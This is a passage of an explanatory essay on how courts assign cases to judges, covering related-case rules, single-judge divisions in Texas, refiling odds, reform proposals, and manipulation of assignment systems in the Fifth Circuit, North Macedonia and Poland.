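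A court can remove judges with conflicts of interest before the draw, or draw first and repeat the draw if the chosen judge has to step aside. The probabilities are the same either way. If one of ten judges who are equally likely to be drawn has a conflict, each of the others has a one-in-nine chance of getting the case. But a judge who withdraws after the draw has seen the case and might be leaving for another reason. Checking shareholdings and former clients beforehand reduces the number of these withdrawals, though some conflicts will emerge only later.

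Nobody should be able to reduce their workload by withdrawing from an assignment. If a judge in the Central District of California withdraws within 120 days, the clerk puts a card for that judge back in the deck. If the judge withdraws later from a civil case, the colleague who inherits it may give that judge a case of similar weight in return, and the judge who withdrew can appeal if the replacement is too burdensome.

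The rule for choosing a replacement also affects what a party gains from removing a judge. If the court draws again from nine remaining judges, a party that gets a hostile judge disqualified has an 11% chance of getting its favourite. If the rules name a substitute in advance, the party knows who will come next. Naming substitutes therefore prevents officials from choosing a replacement, but makes a weak request for disqualification more tempting. German schedules usually name substitutes in advance. The 2026 plan of the regional court Landgericht Nürnberg-Fürth has separate sections on substitutes from other chambers, supplementary judges and urgent duty. New York's rules require a new draw after a disqualification, but when a judge dies or resigns, the committee first offers the cases to any judge willing to take them.

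Urgent requests may not be able to wait for the assigned judge. In New York's Southern District, judges choose their turns as duty judge in order of seniority, and each serves up to three weeks a year. A lawyer who knows the roster could time an emergency application to reach a particular judge. If the duty judge rejects a request as not urgent, the party cannot take it to the next duty judge unless circumstances have changed, and any later request to modify an emergency order goes back to the judge who made it. These rules limit the benefit of timing an application, but the duty judge can take over the whole case if the assigned judge consents.

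### The related-case rule and stop-and-frisk

Related-case rules save judges duplicated work, spare witnesses from testifying twice and reduce the risk of contradictory orders. They also give a party an unusually strong way to influence the assignment. In a court of 25 judges with equal weights, a successful claim that two cases are related raises the chance of getting the judge from the earlier case from 4% to 100%.

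Macfarlane's 2014 study describes how such a rule brought 14 years of major lawsuits about policing in New York to Judge Shira Scheindlin. The suits challenged "stop-and-frisk", in which officers stop people on the street and search them for weapons. The first, *Daniels v. City of New York*, was randomly assigned to Scheindlin in 1999. It ended in a settlement that required the police to record every stop and share the data with the plaintiffs' lawyers. In 2007 the lawyers returned to complain that illegal stops were increasing. Scheindlin suggested a new lawsuit and added, "You can certainly mark it as related".

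They filed *Floyd v. City of New York* in January 2008, relying on the data from the settlement, and Scheindlin accepted it as related to *Daniels*. *Davis*, about patrols in public housing, followed in 2010 as related to *Floyd*. *Ligon*, about private apartment buildings, followed in 2012 as related to *Davis*. In August 2013, after a trial in *Floyd*, Scheindlin ordered changes to police policy, appointed a monitor and required some officers to wear cameras. An appeals panel later removed Scheindlin from *Floyd* and *Ligon*. According to the ABA Journal, the panel said the judge's conduct at a related hearing and comments to the media gave reasonable grounds to question Scheindlin's impartiality.

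At the time, the judge with the earlier case had "sole discretion" to accept or reject the new one. Macfarlane argues that this let one judge control the development of a whole area of constitutional law, with authority close to that of an appeals court. Lawyers for the plaintiffs disagreed. Christopher Dunn, who represented the *Ligon* plaintiffs, said it would make no sense for different judges to handle the cases. Baher Azmy wrote in a letter to the *New York Times* that court rules required lawyers to mark similar cases as related or risk financial penalties.

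These positions are compatible, since the lawyers may have followed the rule exactly and the rule may still have given them and the judge too much influence. Macfarlane's study follows one line of cases, so it cannot show how other judges would have ruled. But only the first of the four suits reached Scheindlin by chance, and the efficiency argument weakens as the chain of cases grows. *Ligon* and *Daniels*, for example, concerned different police programmes and started 13 years apart.

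The court tightened its rule in December 2013. Under the 2021 version, civil cases are not related merely because they share legal issues or parties. Both cases must normally still be pending, or the earlier one must be on appeal. The filing party must explain the connection in writing, opponents can object, and a committee of three judges can overrule the acceptance of a case as related and send it to a random draw. Another reason to limit such transfers, according to a note to the rule, is that the law benefits when several judges consider the same legal question.

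The new rule would probably have changed how *Floyd* was assigned. *Daniels* had ended a month before *Floyd* began, so the court would have presumed the two cases unrelated. But the rule makes an exception for suits that enforce an earlier settlement, and the plaintiffs might have framed their complaint as one. Another provision lets any judge transfer a case, related or not, to any willing colleague after notifying the committee.

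The Central District of California limits the number of transfers instead. Once a judge has accepted fifteen cases as related to the same earlier one, a committee reviews the group and may choose another way to assign them. The judge also normally stops getting credit for further related cases, so taking more of them means extra work.

### Fixed schedules against lotteries

Germany's annual plans handle most of these problems without a draw, so an official who follows one cannot repeat a draw or tamper with random numbers. Kern lists the date of filing, the defendant's address and the first letter of the defendant's surname as common criteria besides subject matter.

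Parties can also exploit a plan by choosing whom to sue, not only when. A plaintiff with a choice of defendants might sue the one whose initial leads to the chamber the plaintiff prefers. Kern writes that German lawyers manoeuvre to reach or avoid particular judges, and that opposing lawyers sometimes cooperate to avoid a judge neither wants. Kern gives no figures for how often this happens, but thinks the strict system works well despite it. A court president with discretion could match cases to judges' expertise more closely, but one with strong views could also send abortion or asylum cases to like-minded judges.

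The hardest part of a fixed plan is changing it mid-year. In November 2014 an overworked criminal chamber in Rostock asked for relief. On 19 November the committee of judges responsible for the plan created an extra chamber and gave it every case that had reached the old one since 1 August, unless the old chamber opened main proceedings by 24 November. For several days, the old chamber's judges could therefore keep a case by opening proceedings or give it away by waiting. The Federal Constitutional Court (2017) held that this violated the rights of defendants whom the extra chamber had convicted of tax offences. A plan must determine the judge "blindly", and this one let judges influence who would decide a case already before them.

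A court can combine a plan with a lottery by fixing the pools, the points and the treatment of absences a year ahead, then drawing from the eligible judges. Officials would have little discretion over the odds, and parties could calculate the odds but not predict the result. The court would still have to show that it ran the draw honestly, which it would not need to do if it used only a schedule.

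### What a complete published rule must specify

Gaps in a rule leave room for discretion. When a New York judge with 15 shareholder suits against Bank of America moved to the appeals court in 2010, the bank asked for a random reassignment. The chief judge chose the replacement personally, explaining that the suits had originally come from other districts. Macfarlane notes that the rules did not cover such cases. Even where a rule exists, it may be hard to find. In a review of Macfarlane's later article on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Coleman says that the Western District of Texas has more than 166 general orders online and the Southern District of Florida thousands, with assignment provisions scattered among them.

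A rule is complete if an outsider who has it, together with the assignment history, can calculate every judge's probability of getting a given case. For that it must specify:

- who belongs to the pool, when the court fixes the list for each case, and who may change it;
- each judge's weight, including reductions for part-time work, seniority and other duties;
- how the court classifies or scores cases, and who checks information supplied by the parties;
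- exactly how past assignments affect the next draw, when any deck refills, and how the count treats absent and new judges;
- who decides on conflicts of interest, and whether a replacement comes from a fresh draw or a list of substitutes;
- how the court chooses duty judges, and when an urgent matter returns to the assigned judge;
- what makes cases related, who decides, how the other side can object, and how many cases one judge may collect;
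- who may depart from the rule, on what grounds, and what happens in situations it does not cover.

The ENCJ standards add that courts should record the reasons for any departure and tell the parties who will hear their case early enough for them to challenge the choice.

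## How litigants choose their judge

A court can publish a complete assignment rule and still let one party choose the judge. In September 2022 David Godbey, the new chief judge of the federal Northern District of Texas, ordered the clerk to give every case filed in Amarillo to Matthew Kacsmaryk, the only judge based there. Two months later a group of anti-abortion physicians sued in Amarillo over federal rules that let patients receive abortion pills by post. Brookings' *Effort to curb judge-shopping at the federal courts explained* (2024) describes how the court's rules let the physicians be sure who would hear their case. Kacsmaryk's opposition to abortion was well known, and in April 2023 he ruled for the physicians with an order covering the whole country. The order never took effect, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court threw the case out because the physicians had no standing to sue.

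### How a single-judge division works

The Northern District of Texas runs from Dallas to Amarillo, a drive of up to six hours. Congress split it into seven divisions so that people in remote towns would have a courthouse nearby. A plaintiff uses those divisions to seek a particular judge in three steps.

The plaintiff first needs a district where the law allows the suit. A suit against a federal agency can usually be filed in any district where a plaintiff is based, so the state of Texas can choose among all four federal districts in the state. A private group may have to arrange a local presence, and the physicians' organisation had incorporated in Amarillo three months before it sued. The plaintiff then picks a division and files there. Since 1988 no federal statute has required a civil suit to have a link with the division, although a local rule may require one. The court's assignment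 order determines the chance of getting each judge in that division. In Fort Worth the clerk draws among three judges, while in Amarillo only one is available. An earlier order had sent a random 5% of Amarillo's civil cases to the chief judge in Dallas, but that still left plaintiffs a 95% chance of getting the judge they wanted.

After that the case normally stays where it is. The opponent can ask for a transfer to another courthouse, but the judge the plaintiff chose decides that request.

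If the court had drawn at random from all 16 of its judges, the physicians would have had about a 6% chance of getting Kacsmaryk. Filing in Amarillo raised that chance to 100%.

Texas itself repeatedly filed this way. Stephen Vladeck, then a law professor at the University of Texas, examined 28 of the state's suits against the Biden administration. Casady (2022) reported that the state had filed 20 of them in Texas, and that 19 of those went to judges appointed by Republican presidents. Even if three-quarters of the judges in Texas were Republican appointees, random assignment would send them 19 or more of 20 suits only about 2% of the time. Vladeck's *US v. Texas amicus brief* includes the division orders in force when the state filed and a list of Democratic challenges to Trump policies that had gone to Republican appointees.

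Other conservative plaintiffs made similar choices. *The courts where nationwide injunctions are originating*, a CBS News analysis of suits with national impact, found that the small Texas cities of Victoria and Amarillo were the first and third most common venues for challenges to the Biden administration.

### Patent suits in Waco

Alan Albright worked for nearly two decades as an intellectual property litigator before becoming a judge of the Western District of Texas in 2018. He lived in Austin but set up chambers 100 miles north in Waco, where the courthouse had no judge. He promoted the new court to patent lawyers in speeches and interviews. Plaintiffs could file in Waco against any company with a place of business in the district, including Austin's technology firms. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) report in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* that the district's new patent cases rose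 from 17 a quarter to about 140. By 2021, one in four American patent suits was filed in Waco.

On 25 July 2022 the court began spreading Waco's patent cases among all twelve of its judges, which gave the researchers a rare before-and-after comparison. Albright's share of new patent cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%, and filings in Waco fell by 71%, from 76 a month to 22. Most plaintiffs who had been filing patent suits in the district stopped. The drop was sharpest among firms that make money by enforcing patents rather than by selling products. Plaintiffs with valuable but weak patents were also especially likely to leave.

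The figures leave out cases that shared a patent with a pending one, since those still went to the judge who had the earlier case. They also don't show how many of the lost filings moved to other favourable courts. Two of the three researchers acknowledged funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, which are often the defendants in such suits. But counts of filings leave little room for bias, and *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026) has since appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*.

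Plaintiffs chose Waco largely because of the timetable. Albright's standard schedule set a trial about 18 months after the case began. A company accused of infringement can ask the patent office to reconsider whether a patent is valid, but the review also takes about 18 months, and the office often declined to start one if a trial would finish first. A plaintiff with a doubtful patent could therefore avoid the review by getting an early trial date. Ganglmair and colleagues compared cases randomly assigned to Albright after July 2022 with cases randomly assigned to other judges. Albright's cases got earlier trial dates, and the parties were less likely to dispute whether the invention was of a kind that can be patented.

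*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) finds that favourable procedure also attracts plaintiffs in political cases. So a study that compares only how often plaintiffs win before each judge will miss part of what attracts them. For example, many patent suits settle, and the threat of an early, expensive trial raises the price of a settlement even if the plaintiff would eventually lose.

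Flooding a court with patent suits may also have harmed people with no connection to the patent business. *Forum Crowding*, an empirical study in the *California Law Review*, examined the effect on criminal and civil rights cases. Those cases have stricter rules about where they can be heard, so the parties cannot go elsewhere, and the study concludes that the cases may get less attention in some crowded courts.

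### Large bankruptcies in Houston

In 2016 the bankruptcy court for the Southern District of Texas, in Houston, deliberately created a small pool by sending large corporate reorganisations to a panel of two judges, David Jones and Marvin Isgur, with each case heard by only one of them. Specialisation was a reasonable aim, but a company that liked both judges could be certain of getting one it liked.

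Companies across the country could use the panel because bankruptcy law lets a company file wherever an affiliate has a case pending. A group based elsewhere can set up a small Texas subsidiary, put it into bankruptcy first, and then file for the rest of the group there. The bankruptcy scholar Adam Levitin calculated that 39% of the large public companies that filed in 2020 ended up before Jones.

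The company in debt and its lawyers make this choice, while smaller creditors, former employees and people with injury claims have to accept it. Concentrating the cases also meant that one judge's misconduct could affect many of them. Jones resigned in October 2023 after it became public that he had a long relationship with a lawyer whose firm had often appeared in the court, and litigation over the firm's fees followed in many of the cases.

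### Filing again until the draw comes out right

When a court assigns judges by lot, a party can raise its chance of getting a favourable judge by filing the same suit several times. If a share *f* of the judges is favourable, the chance that at least one of *k* filings reaches a favourable judge is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of judges who are favourable | 1 filing | 2 filings | 5 filings | 10 filings |
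|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |

A party can stop filing as soon as it gets a judge it likes. With a favourable share of 20% and a limit of five attempts, it makes 3.4 filings on average, which cost about $1,400 at the federal filing fee of $405. The formula assumes independent draws. If the court instead deals from a deck with one card for each of ten judges, two of them favourable, five filings in a row from a fresh deck reach a favourable judge 78% of the time, because no unfavourable judge can come up twice.

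Fackrell's *Judge Shopping & Schedule A* describes a form of judge shopping in the Northern District of Illinois. In "Schedule A" cases, a brand or patent owner sues many online sellers at once and lists them in an attachment. If the case goes to an unwelcome judge, some plaintiffs immediately drop all the defendants but one and file a new case against the rest, which goes to a randomly chosen new judge. Some repeat the process. Fackrell calls this tactic "defendant pinching". The plaintiff gives up very little, because only one seller remains in the case before the first judge.

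Federal procedure limits the simplest kind of refiling. A plaintiff may withdraw a suit once without penalty before the defendant responds, but withdrawing the same claim a second time counts as losing it. The plaintiff therefore gets two draws, which give a 36% chance of a favourable judge if a fifth of the judges are favourable. Lawyers may be able to get round the limit by amending the complaint, as in Illinois, or by finding new plaintiffs. In 2022, lawyers challenging Alabama's ban on some medical treatments for transgender minors dropped their suits after an unwelcome assignment, and some of them filed another within days for different families. According to The Texas Tribune's *With an eye on Amarillo courthouse, U.S. senators push to stop federal judge shopping* (2024), a panel of three judges concluded that this was judge shopping. The tactic failed because the new suit ended up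 with the same judge.

Separate groups can produce the same effect without breaking any rule. Suppose five organisations challenge one federal policy in five courts, each with a 20% chance of a favourable judge. If any one judge can block the policy nationwide, the challengers have a 67% chance of at least one favourable judge, and the government has to win all five cases to keep the policy in force.

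### The 2024 policy and the court that refused it

In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, a body of 26 federal judges chaired by the Chief Justice, adopted a policy that a civil suit seeking to block or compel a state or federal action should go to a judge drawn from the whole district, wherever in the district the plaintiff files. According to U.S. Courts, the committee reasoned that a nearby courthouse matters less when the ruling may affect an entire state or the country. The Central District of California's order for statewide and nationwide suits works the same way.

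Under the policy, a district may still assign every private suit in a division to one judge, even though the policy grew out of a study of patent cases and the committee noticed similar problems in bankruptcy. The policy also does not address the choice between districts, and it is only advisory. Brookings points out that Congress gave each district court the power to write its own assignment rules and allowed the Conference only to make suggestions on this subject. The Conference's press release sounded like an order, but guidance issued a few days later satisfied opponents that the policy was not one. Congress has given the power to issue orders to the judicial councils, the committees of judges that supervise the courts in each region.

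Senator Chuck Schumer urged the Northern District of Texas to adopt the policy. Godbey answered that the "consensus" among the district's judges was to change nothing "at this time". Talking Points Memo noted that one of those judges then told the *New York Times* there was no such consensus.

Most other courts accepted the advice. Massachusetts adopted a similar rule in February 2025, a few weeks after opponents of the Trump administration filed a major case there. The rule matters for Springfield and Worcester, which each have a single judge appointed by a Democratic president. Vladeck told CBS News in 2025 that the Northern District of Texas was in effect the only holdout. But one holdout can be enough for a plaintiff who can file there, and a state or a national organisation with a member in Amarillo usually can.

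### The case for leaving divisions alone

*Single-Minded Criticism of Single-Judge Divisions* (McConnell, 2025) defends single-judge divisions by arguing that thinly populated areas need access to a court but don't have enough cases to occupy several judges. McConnell is a Republican senator from Kentucky, which has one-judge divisions in Paducah, Frankfort and London. Single-judge courts also have a long history, and one judge, John Watrous, heard every federal case in Texas from 1845 to 1857. *Forum Shopping, Forum Shaming, and the Fear of Being Booed* (Ho, 2025), by a judge on the federal appeals court that covers Texas, also defends local justice against the 2024 policy.

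This is a good argument for keeping the Amarillo courthouse open, which the policy does not threaten. Someone injured in a car crash there would still get the local judge. Mead replies in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* that Congress did not create these divisions for plaintiffs like the state of Texas, which gains no convenience from filing in a remote town. Only local plaintiffs who challenge a government rule because it affects them have a genuine complaint. A rancher near Amarillo who wanted to block a federal land regulation might have to argue before a judge from Dallas.

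A second defence is legal. McConnell told the chief judge of a Kentucky district that the court had no duty to follow the policy, and that any change to the assignment statute was up to Congress. This seems legally right, but it shows only that a court may refuse the policy, not why it should. The same statute also lets each court adopt district-wide assignment whenever it likes.

The strongest defence of judge shopping is that the other side does it too. Josh Blackman, a law professor, lists examples on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. New York's Democratic attorney general could sue in Albany, the state capital, with an even chance of drawing a Republican appointee, but usually files in New York City's Southern District. Maryland's attorney general sued Trump in the Greenbelt division, where Democratic presidents had appointed all the judges, rather than in Baltimore. When Trump returned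 to office, his opponents filed many cases in Massachusetts, which had 34 of the more than 300 cases that CBS News was tracking in 2025.

Mead and the Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, answer that picking a pool of judges differs in kind from picking a judge. The Brennan Center compares it to jury selection, where a prosecutor may strike some jurors from a random pool but may not hand-pick jurors. The difference may instead be one of degree. If half of the country's judges would favour a plaintiff, filing in a district where 80% would do so adds 30 points to the chance of a favourable judge, and filing before a known ally adds 50. The gap is smaller still in a place like Greenbelt if party predicts the result well. However, a plaintiff who knows the exact judge can tailor the complaint to that judge's past opinions and avoid an unpredictable member of a friendly bench.

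Brookings describes a commentator's conservative objection that judges in remote Texas divisions tend to be younger and more open to new legal theories, so the policy would push innovative conservative suits towards less sympathetic city judges. That may well be true, but it is an argument for letting plaintiffs keep an advantage they gain by choosing the judge.

### Whether the reforms have worked

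Daniel and Alex Klerman measured forum shopping and judge shopping in challenges to immigration policies under the Biden and Trump administrations. Liberal and conservative plaintiffs both chose favourable courts, but only conservative plaintiffs chose individual judges, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026).

The Brennan Center thinks liberal lawyers judge-shop less partly because most single-judge divisions currently have conservative judges, so the result does not mean that liberal lawyers have more scruples. The Alabama case also shows that lawyers on the liberal side will seek a particular assignment when they think they can get one, though it was not an immigration case and so is not in the Klermans' data. The pattern could reverse if retirements and appointments over the next decade put liberal judges in the small divisions.

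Klerman and Klerman also looked at two attempts to reduce shopping, the 2024 policy and the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA*, and conclude from the limited evidence so far that neither has been effective. In *CASA*, decided on 27 June 2025, the court held that an injunction may go no further than necessary to protect the parties who sued, as Lawfare explains. In principle this should make a friendly judge less valuable, because one judge in Amarillo could no longer use a broader injunction to halt a policy for everyone.

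Both failures have plausible explanations. The policy does not bind the court that attracted the most criticism, and *CASA* left other ways to get broad relief. Plaintiffs can sue as a class on behalf of everyone affected, and a state can argue that only a broad order would protect it fully. The Supreme Court also did not decide whether judges may still set aside a federal regulation altogether under the statute that governs agencies. However, the ruling is recent, and lawyers may still be adjusting to it.

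By 2026 the federal government was using the Texas courts itself. The Justice Department usually defends federal rules, so it has little control over where the case is heard. It gains that control when it sues, or when a friendly plaintiff sues and the department agrees. In June 2026 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office and an organisation linked to a Trump adviser asked a judge in Texas to block a Biden-era immigration rule. *Paxton, Trump adviser's org win bid to block immigration rule* (García and Runnels, 2026) reports that the federal agency then agreed to the request, and compares the case with a 2025 suit that ended a 24-year-old Texas law on university tuition. According to Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge*, the whole matter took five hours.

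Ordinary judge shopping still leaves an opponent who can ask for a transfer or appeal. In the abortion pill case, the government opposed the physicians, appealed and eventually won. When both sides want the same judge and the same order, nobody appeals or asks for a transfer. The resulting judgment can also be harder for a later administration to undo than a policy decision.

By September 2026 the Justice Department was increasingly bringing cases in the court of Reed O'Connor, chief judge of the Northern District of Texas. Mattathias Schwartz of the *New York Times*, who had examined the court, discussed the wider pattern that month with KERA News, a Texas broadcaster. He observed that the administration attacks "rogue" judges who block its policies on their own authority, but complains much less when a single judge in North Texas rules in its favour. In October the Federal Trade Commission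 sued a transgender health organisation in a conservative-friendly Texas venue, possibly the same one. The suit renewed the argument, according to Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate*.

### What Congress could change

In July 2026 Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill named after James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Schmitt calls Boasberg "the poster child for a rogue judge" in *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026). The bill would require every district court to assign civil cases at random, under a rule that prevents parties, lawyers and judges from influencing which judge gets a case.

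A later clause in the U.S. Senate's *BOASBERG Act* (2026) undoes much of this. It provides that nothing in the bill's district court provisions prevents a court from assigning the cases filed in a division "to 1 or more judges", so Amarillo could continue to send every case to one judge. However, the bill would bar chief judges from assigning cases to themselves, and it would require courts to publish their rules, explain each reassignment and report the number of reassignments each year. Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* reported that court observers expected little change from the bill.

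Two of the bill's other provisions would cause problems. Courts would have to keep the emergency duty judge's name secret, which would make it harder for litigants to time an urgent request to reach a particular judge, but also harder for outsiders to check that the right judge was on duty. The bill would also reassign a case to a new judge by lot whenever the Supreme Court reversed the first judge or put one of that judge's orders on hold. Because a hold is provisional, a judge could be taken off a case before there was a final decision that the order was wrong.

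An earlier Democratic proposal, the Fair Courts Act, would have limited any judge's chance of being assigned a case to 25% in most civil cases, according to Talking Points Memo's *Democrats Spitball Fixes To Judge Shopping While Right-Wing Actors 'Game The System'*. The Waco figures suggest that a cap can work, since many plaintiffs left when their odds of getting Albright fell to about one in nine. But four like-minded judges with a 25% chance each would satisfy the cap and still guarantee a plaintiff a sympathetic judge. To address this, the bill would have required a three-judge panel for any order with nationwide effect, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. Congress had used such panels from 1910 for constitutional challenges to state laws, and later to federal ones, before abolishing most of them in 1976. In *Democrats unveil another bill taking aim at judge shopping tactics*,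 Senator Ron Wyden accepted that plaintiffs might still shop among regions, but argued that three judges are a stronger check on one outlier.

Klerman and Klerman would go further and draw a judge at random from the whole country for any litigation of national importance. With more than 600 district judges, a plaintiff's chance of getting a particular one would be under 0.2%, and filing in Amarillo or Boston would not change that chance. A partial precedent is the lottery used when several parties challenge the same federal regulation directly in different appeals courts, which chooses one of those courts to hear all the challenges.

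The proposal has several costs:

- Somebody would have to decide which cases are nationally important, and a plaintiff with a friendly local judge would write a complaint that looked narrow.
- Parties, witnesses and lawyers might have to travel across the country or rely on video hearings.
- Appeals courts in different regions interpret federal law differently, so Congress would have to say whether the precedents of the place of filing or those of the judge's home court apply.
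- The draw would prevent the choice of an extreme judge but would not prevent an extreme judge from being drawn, so one person chosen by luck could still stop a national policy.

Filing repeatedly would also become a more effective way to get a favourable judge, unless the court combined related suits. If half of all judges nationwide would favour the challengers, five separate suits would give them a 97% chance of drawing at least one of those judges. The appeals court lottery avoids this by sending all the challenges to the one court it selects. Parties can still affect the odds by filing in more places, because the draw includes only courts where someone has filed a timely challenge.

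*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* doubts that reforms limited to one court or one kind of case can end the practice, and suggests giving both parties some ability to shop. A court could do this by drawing three names at random and letting each side strike one. If the parties rank the judges in opposite orders, the middle judge of the three always remains. A judge from the most plaintiff-friendly tenth of the pool would then get the case only if at least two of the three names came from that tenth. In a large pool, this happens 2.8% of the time, while a single random draw would pick such a judge 10% of the time.

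## How officials steer cases inside court systems

Litigants can influence which judge they get only by choosing where, when and how often to file. Judges and court staff run the assignment system, so they can change which judges are in the pool, hold a case back until the pool suits them, or replace the judge after the draw. They had these powers when courts kept paper calendars, and mostly still have them now that a program makes the draw.

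### The Fifth Circuit's civil rights panels

In the early 1960s the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit covered six southern states and heard many of the most important lawsuits over racial segregation. Its chief judge, Elbert Tuttle, and three colleagues, Richard Rives, John Brown and John Minor Wisdom, usually ruled for the black plaintiffs. In July 1963 another member of the court, Ben Cameron of Mississippi, accused them in a published dissent of stacking the panels that heard these cases. He called them "The Four" and counted 25 race cases over two years, in 22 of which they made up a majority of the panel.

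The court had nine active judges. If each panel had been an independent random draw of three, at least two of The Four would have sat on 40% of panels. The chance of this happening 22 or more times in 25 is roughly one in a million. The panels were therefore almost certainly not drawn at random, but the court did not claim to draw lots, and the figure does not show why the pattern arose. Illness, travel and visiting judges may account for some of it. Cameron also chose which cases to count.

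Two reliable votes were enough to decide a case on these three-judge panels, so whoever chose the judges could largely settle the result. Many people now admire The Four, and other southern judges might have delayed desegregation for years. But a chief judge who favoured segregation could have used the same power to protect it.

The court later separated the job of putting judges on panels from the job of assigning cases to those panels. An official who forms a panel without knowing which cases it will hear can still favour some combinations of judges, but can't easily match a combination to a particular lawsuit.

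### North Macedonia's bypassed lottery

Officials can keep these powers even after a court adopts software to assign cases. North Macedonia's courts use a case-management program that is supposed to assign each case to a judge at random. In 2017 an inspection found that staff had assigned cases by hand, that the yearly plan for distributing work among the judges had changed ten times in two years, and that 860 cases had no judge.

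Someone who assigns a case by hand skips the draw. Changing the yearly plan is subtler because the draw still runs, but with different names, and a shorter list raises the chances of everyone left on it. A stock of unassigned cases makes this method more useful, since an official who knows that the plan is about to change can hold a case until it does. The plan changed ten times in two years, or about once every ten weeks.

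All of this can have innocent causes. Judges retire or fall ill, courts fall behind, and staff may have to assign an urgent case by hand when the program fails. Prosecutors nevertheless charged Vladimir Panchevski, a former president of the criminal court in Skopje, the capital, over how the court allocated cases. In 2022 an appeals court ordered a retrial. Whether or not he is guilty, anyone who could edit the plan or leave a file in a drawer could have exploited the weaknesses that the inspection found.

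### Who controls the Polish lottery

Poland moved much of the power over case assignment to its Ministry of Justice. In July 2017 it changed the law so that courts assign cases within each category by lot. The main exception, according to the Constitutional Tribunal's *The Minister of Justice’s Regulation amending the Regulation on the Rules* (2025), is for the judge on call, who takes urgent matters such as those a court must by law decide within 72 hours. The ministry developed the software, called SLPS from the Polish for "random case allocation system", and the minister sets the rules for it by regulation.

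When SLPS began, the minister was also prosecutor general, so the head of the prosecution service was responsible for the program that chose the judge in criminal trials. People outside the ministry had no good way to rule out tampering with the draws, though this does not show that any took place.

The ePaństwo Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns for open government, went to court to obtain the algorithm. The ministry eventually published a 46-page description without the source code. A judge or lawyer can use the description to check whether the rule is sensible, for example in how it treats a judge who already has many cases, but not whether the program follows the rule. The source code would help, but they would still need to know that the ministry's server runs that version and that nobody picked the random numbers. Cryptographic methods can prove some of this.

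Even a perfect program would leave local officials with a good deal of influence, because someone in each court has to categorize each case and tell the system which judges are available. If an official wrongly records four of five judges as absent, a fair draw will always pick the fifth.

### One judge drawn and two chosen

Until 2025 SLPS drew all three members of a panel. On 29 September that year the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, issued a regulation under which it draws only the reporting judge, who prepares the case for the other two. Żurek said, as reported by the Polish political news site 300Polityka (2025), that the other two would be chosen under clear rules that the court's president sets and the college, a governing body of the court, reviews beforehand. He said that drawing whole panels at random had put the same judge on several at once, "running between hearings", which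 had slowed cases down. Judges had nicknamed the system "ziobrolotek", a play on the lottery and on Zbigniew Ziobro, the minister who introduced it.

The complaint about scheduling is plausible. If a court with twelve judges randomly draws a panel of three for each of two cases, the panels will share at least one judge 62% of the time, and the court cannot then hear both cases at once. If the same judges sat in four fixed panels, two cases would clash only 25% of the time.

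Critics mainly objected that the minister had replaced a lottery required by statute with a choice made by officials. Poland's president and the National Council of the Judiciary, which has a role in appointing judges, took the regulation to the Constitutional Tribunal, which unanimously ruled against much of it on 12 November 2025. The Tribunal objected that the regulation let the head of a court division designate panel members, although the law requires a draw. It also objected to a new power for court presidents to change a panel. Under the statute, a panel may change only if it can no longer hear the case or faces a lasting obstacle to doing so. Another complaint was that the minister had substantially changed the draft of 14 August after consulting the Council on it.

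The Tribunal is an awkward authority on how to compose a court lawfully, because on 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that the Tribunal itself is no longer an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. In *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, Jaraczewski and Pech (2026) firmly support that conclusion and even ask whether the EU court should have taken the Tribunal's output seriously at all.

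The objection deserves an answer whoever makes it, because a minister cannot normally use a regulation to change what a statute requires. Żurek's argument that random panels are inefficient is a reason to ask parliament to amend the law. How much the change helps a manipulator depends on the president's rules. If the head of a division picks the other two members case by case, that official controls a majority of the panel. If the rules fix the members in advance, the draw of the reporting judge effectively selects the whole panel, and nobody chooses members after the case arrives.

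But whoever writes those rules can still influence the results. Suppose four of the 12 judges favour a particular kind of party. A panel drawn at random has a favourable majority 24% of the time. A president who forms four fixed panels can put two favourable judges on each of two panels, so that half of all cases go to a favourable majority, or one on each panel, so that none do. Either way, every judge has the same chance of being the reporting judge, and a test of the draw alone would show nothing wrong. The court could avoid the problem by drawing lots once a year to form the fixed panels, which would keep most of the scheduling benefit.

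### Taking a case away from its judge

Officials who dislike the result of a draw may be able to undo it later. In October 2021 the college of the regional court in Słupsk, in northern Poland, took about 70 pending cases from one of the court's judges without her consent. According to *Indépendance des juges* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment that followed, such a decision must rest on objective and precise criteria, and the college must give reasons, so that others can rule out an arbitrary removal or a disguised disciplinary penalty.

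The reasons for a removal matter because it can both send a particular case to a different judge and warn the other judges at the court. A judge who knows she may lose 70 files over an unwelcome ruling has a reason to rule differently, even if nobody ever reassigns another case.

The college in the Słupsk case acted as a body, but the president of a Slovak district court acted alone in the events behind *DMD Group v. Slovakia* (2010). The president changed the work schedule, took over a debt enforcement case, and decided it the same day. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a tribunal established by law. It reached the same result in *Miracle Europe v. Hungary* (2016), in which the head of the national office for the judiciary had used a discretionary power to move a lawsuit to another court.

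In both cases an official made a decision about one particular lawsuit. The German principle of the lawful judge is meant to prevent this kind of steering, and the German Constitutional Court applied it in the Rostock case, where judges could keep or give away pending trials by choosing when to open them. The European courts have been more tolerant of changes that are general and temporary. In another judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a court president may require judges to sit for a time in a second chamber as well as their own, provided that there is a legitimate reason and a basis in national rules, the posting is strictly limited in time, and the judges keep the cases they already have. The last condition is especially useful because it stops a president from using a temporary posting to remove a judge from an inconvenient trial.

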